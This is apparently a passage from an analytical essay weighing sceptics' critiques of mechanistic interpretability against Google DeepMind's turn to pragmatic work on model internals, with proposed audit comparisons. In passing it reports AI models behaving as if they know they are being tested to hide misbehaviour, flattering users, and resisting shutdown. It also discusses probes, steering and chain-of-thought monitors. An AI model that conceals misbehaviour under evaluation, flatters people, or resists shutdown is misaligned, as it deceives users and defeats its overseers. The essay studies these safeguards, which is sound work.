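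Segerie's evidence about talent came from people entering the field. At the end of ARENA, a training programme, 14 of the 16 research projects in June 2023 were on interpretability, and interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as others. He was less confident that senior researchers were over-represented too. Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie's post but still inferred from these numbers that people were probably overweighting interpretability. Segerie wanted many of these newcomers to choose other careers, whereas Google DeepMind's team now wants them to work on different problems.

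Segerie also argued that interpretability could do harm by giving people a false sense of control, making a company's safety work look better than it is, or helping developers build more capable models. The December post answers other objections but not this one. The change of course may make the second of these harms more pressing, because a company can point to a monitor in its product more easily than to a diagram of a small network.

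### Potts's reply to the sceptics

Christopher Potts of Stanford answered the sceptics in August 2025, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Some of them think nobody can understand large networks. He replied that biologists are not discouraged from studying living things, and that these networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built.

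Potts also rejected the complaint that interpretability had not improved AI models. In 2013 two researchers had developed a method for studying image classifiers and used it to find one that outperformed the others. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, which help a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, had led to better designs for another type of model. He added that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and he counted even informal analysis as interpretability.

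Potts largely agreed with the sceptics on safety. His example was the extreme flattery that users had recently encountered in OpenAI's GPT-4o. People had noticed it in the model's behaviour, traced its causes by "free-form analysis" and fixed it by changing the later training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit. Potts wrote that he could not yet point to a success story in safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour. But he would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected those tests to start failing.

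Potts uses the word "interpretability" a little inconsistently. He counts informal analysis as interpretability when it leads to a better network, but apparently not when it shows why a model flatters people. If he counted both, he would already have a safety success, and if he counted neither, his list of improvements would be shorter.

A month later, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to the case he had been waiting for, though a sceptic could question whether steering a model counts as interpretability.

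### From "and" to "or"

Google DeepMind's team answers that question with a definition. Work is mechanistic if it uses a model's internals, meaning its weights and activations. It is interpretability if it aims to understand or explain the model's behaviour. Since a project can have either property without the other, there are four possibilities:

| | Aims at understanding | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
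| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing how Claude plans a rhyme | "Model internals", such as a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability, such as changing a prompt to learn why Gemini resisted shutdown | Standard machine learning, such as further training to raise a score |

The team used to work only in the top left box, which requires both properties. It now also works in the top right and bottom left boxes, which each require only one, mainly because work there has a good record. It also thinks that many people in the field had already stopped working in the top left box, or had never really worked in it. In its view, SAEs, for instance, have too much approximation error to count as reverse engineering, and they describe what a network represents more than how it computes.

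There is a good practical case for the wider scope, because researchers who can change a prompt and read activations have more ways to test an idea. But it also makes success easier to claim. Segerie, again drawing on Casper, mentioned the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers x, and compares this with a similar list c for each forbidden concept. It blocks the image if the two point in nearly the same direction:

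(x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖) > threshold

If both lists have length 1, this reduces to x · c > threshold. A linear probe works the same way, except that researchers fit its direction to labelled examples. In 2023 the filter was evidence that interpretability could offer nothing better than a crude rule. Under the new definition, it would arguably count as a modest success, in the top right box.

The probes in Gemini took far more work than this, but they can refute only the claim that working with internals is useless, not the claim that reverse engineering would not be worth the effort.

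### Credit for one steering vector

In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, a steering vector made from one pair of short prompts brought out misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had not shown, but it is not obvious whether the result should be credited to interpretability.

Two years earlier, Segerie had written that he didn't know whether steering vectors "really count as interpretability", or how anyone could use them reliably against deception. The team agrees with him about the label, calling the Sonnet project "model internals but not interpretability" because the researchers used the vector mainly for control rather than understanding. But it also says that mechanistic interpretability researchers were the best people for the job, because they had learned to work with internals.

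This seems mostly right. Subtracting the activations takes a few lines of code. It is harder to suspect a perfect score, choose what to suppress, and check that the steering hasn't just damaged the model. Interpretability researchers get a lot of practice at these harder tasks, but so do other careful experimenters, and the team admits that a scientific mindset is "hardly unique to interpretability".

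One could estimate the shares of credit by giving the same audit to different teams. Suppose interpretability researchers find the problem 80 per cent of the time, and other good engineers, with the same access and a short course in steering, find it 60 per cent of the time. Engineers who can study only the model's outputs find it 30 per cent of the time. Then

researchers' skill = 80 − 60 = 20 points
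use of internals = 60 − 30 = 30 points

and in 30 per cent of cases the engineers would have found the problem anyway. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published such a comparison for a steering vector. If the last two teams did equally well, the credit would go to whoever suspected the score.

None of these teams needed to reverse-engineer anything, so the ambitious programme gets little direct credit for the vector. Anthropic's researchers used an SAE to look for concepts to suppress, but someone could have written the pair of prompts without it, because the model's output often included explicit statements that it was being tested.

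Researchers still need interpretability in the narrow sense after steering, because they have to rule out that the vector created the problem it seemed to expose. A team that knows only how to steer could not do this. The new programme therefore depends more on the old one than the table suggests.

### The strongest case for concession

An appendix to the December post is headed "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" The team answers, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes", then says it feels "great" about its "actual goal of ensuring AGI goes well".

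A sceptic need not be persuaded by the second part, since people can describe almost any retreat as a redirection by naming a more general goal. Segerie also wanted AI to go well, but thought interpretability was a poor way to achieve it. If the team now agrees with him about near-complete reverse engineering, it has conceded that point, even if it feels positive about the rest.

The sceptics had also recommended much of what the team now does. Casper asked for useful tasks and comparisons with other methods, and Hendrycks asked for work on high-level directions in a model's activations. Segerie recommended monitoring a model's chain of thought, which he thought in 2023 would be much easier than probing its internals. The team now calls reading the chain of thought "remarkably convenient and powerful", although OpenAI's results with Astra suggest that this may not last.

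Ngo's comments suggest that, to someone who wanted interpretability for its science, the former proponents had started to sound like the sceptic Segerie. In 2023 Ngo told Segerie that he was reasoning about new science in the wrong way, and asked him to imagine Galileo having to justify astronomy by its practical uses. Two years later he made nearly the same objection to Google DeepMind's team, using Newton and Darwin as his examples.

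The team gives special thanks to people who "articulated these points before we did", including Casper, Shlegeris, Greenblatt and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. But it also thanks Marks, Lindsey and Potts, who are not opponents of interpretability. Neither Hendrycks nor Segerie is on the list, though it ends with "likely many others". The team seems to credit people who wanted to do interpretability differently more than people who wanted much less of it.

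That leaves the word "foreseeable". Suppose that in 2023 a sceptic gave full reverse engineering a 5 per cent chance of looking within reach by the end of 2025, and an optimist gave it 30 per cent. It didn't, which the sceptic had thought 95 per cent likely and the optimist 70 per cent. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the sceptic with a probability of

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58 per cent

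which is a small change, because long shots usually fail even when they are worth taking. The proponents' narrower predictions count for more. Google DeepMind's team had expected SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, and says it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would help to steer against something like recognition of tests. If an optimist had given each prediction an 80 per cent chance and a sceptic 40 per cent, each failure would favour the sceptic by 3 to 1. Two independent failures would raise the 50 per cent to 90. But these predictions were about SAEs, so they support a sceptic of SAEs more than a sceptic of the whole field.

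### The strongest case for redirection

A defender of the team would point out that its plans differ from what the sceptics proposed. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted to reduce resources for mechanistic interpretability and plan as if it would not succeed. The team wants to keep the researchers and their tools, and invites more people to join them. If the sceptics had won, some of these researchers would presumably have moved to governance or adversarial testing, and there might have been nobody trained to work with activations available for the audit of Sonnet 4.5.

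The models have also changed. In 2023 they showed little deception or recognition of tests for researchers to investigate, so critics who saw no practical uses could have been right at the time but wrong about later models. It is less convincing to say that the team was waiting for something worth studying, because it had not planned to wait and spent much of 2024 lowering the error of its SAEs.

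Full reverse engineering was also never everyone's goal. In the comments on Segerie's post, a researcher at Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, called the company's interpretability work primarily a bet on "creating new affordances" for other safety techniques. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, each might be able to challenge the other's internal reasoning as well as its arguments. His view is close to the pragmatic position of 2025. His comment shows that the idea was present in the company, but not that it guided the team, which says that in practice it was mainly pursuing general deep understanding.

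The best evidence that the change was a redirection is what the earlier work produced. SAEs and cross-layer transcoders led to unexpected discoveries, such as that Claude plans rhymes, and the natural language autoencoders of 2026 adapt the idea behind SAEs. That adaptation would be stronger evidence if the newer method had depended on SAEs, but someone might have trained a language model to describe activations even if SAEs had never existed.

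### Observations that would tell them apart

If the sceptics were right in general, people who use only inputs and outputs should find nearly everything that people with access to internals find. Researchers could test this by planting problems in models and giving both groups equal time and money. The comparison has to be larger than the auditing games so far. If the group with internals succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other group 60 per cent, the number of audits each needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference is about

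7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

where 7.84 comes from the usual statistical standard. Few companies could organise 156 audits by human experts, but AI agents can now do the auditing. The planted problems would need to include some that the model never mentions in writing, since this is where internals should help most. A tie on those would be strong evidence for Segerie's rule of thumb.

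A win for the group with internals would leave open whether the ambitious work had been necessary. To find out, researchers could repeat the audits with one group of agents that has only probes and steering vectors, and another that also has SAEs, transcoders and their descendants. Any problems that only the second group found would have been missed without the earlier programme. It would help to include problems the organisers hadn't thought of, such as accidental flaws in a dataset, because SAEs have done best at finding things nobody was looking for.

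The projects that interpretability teams choose are also evidence of whether they have conceded the sceptics' case. If most of those projects end up using only inputs and outputs, the teams will have taken Segerie's advice, whatever they call themselves. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Google DeepMind's simple agents for comparing the behaviour of two models are consistent with his advice, but its probes and Anthropic's new tools for reading activations still use model internals.

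The clearest evidence would come from a success for ambitious interpretability. The team has said it would welcome a complex method that verifiably did better on an important task. For example, parameter decomposition might find a hidden goal that probes, steering and prompting had all missed, and do so again on a second model. If the team then put people back on reverse engineering, its change of course would look like a decision about where to work while the methods were weak, but if it didn't, "giving up" would be the more accurate description.
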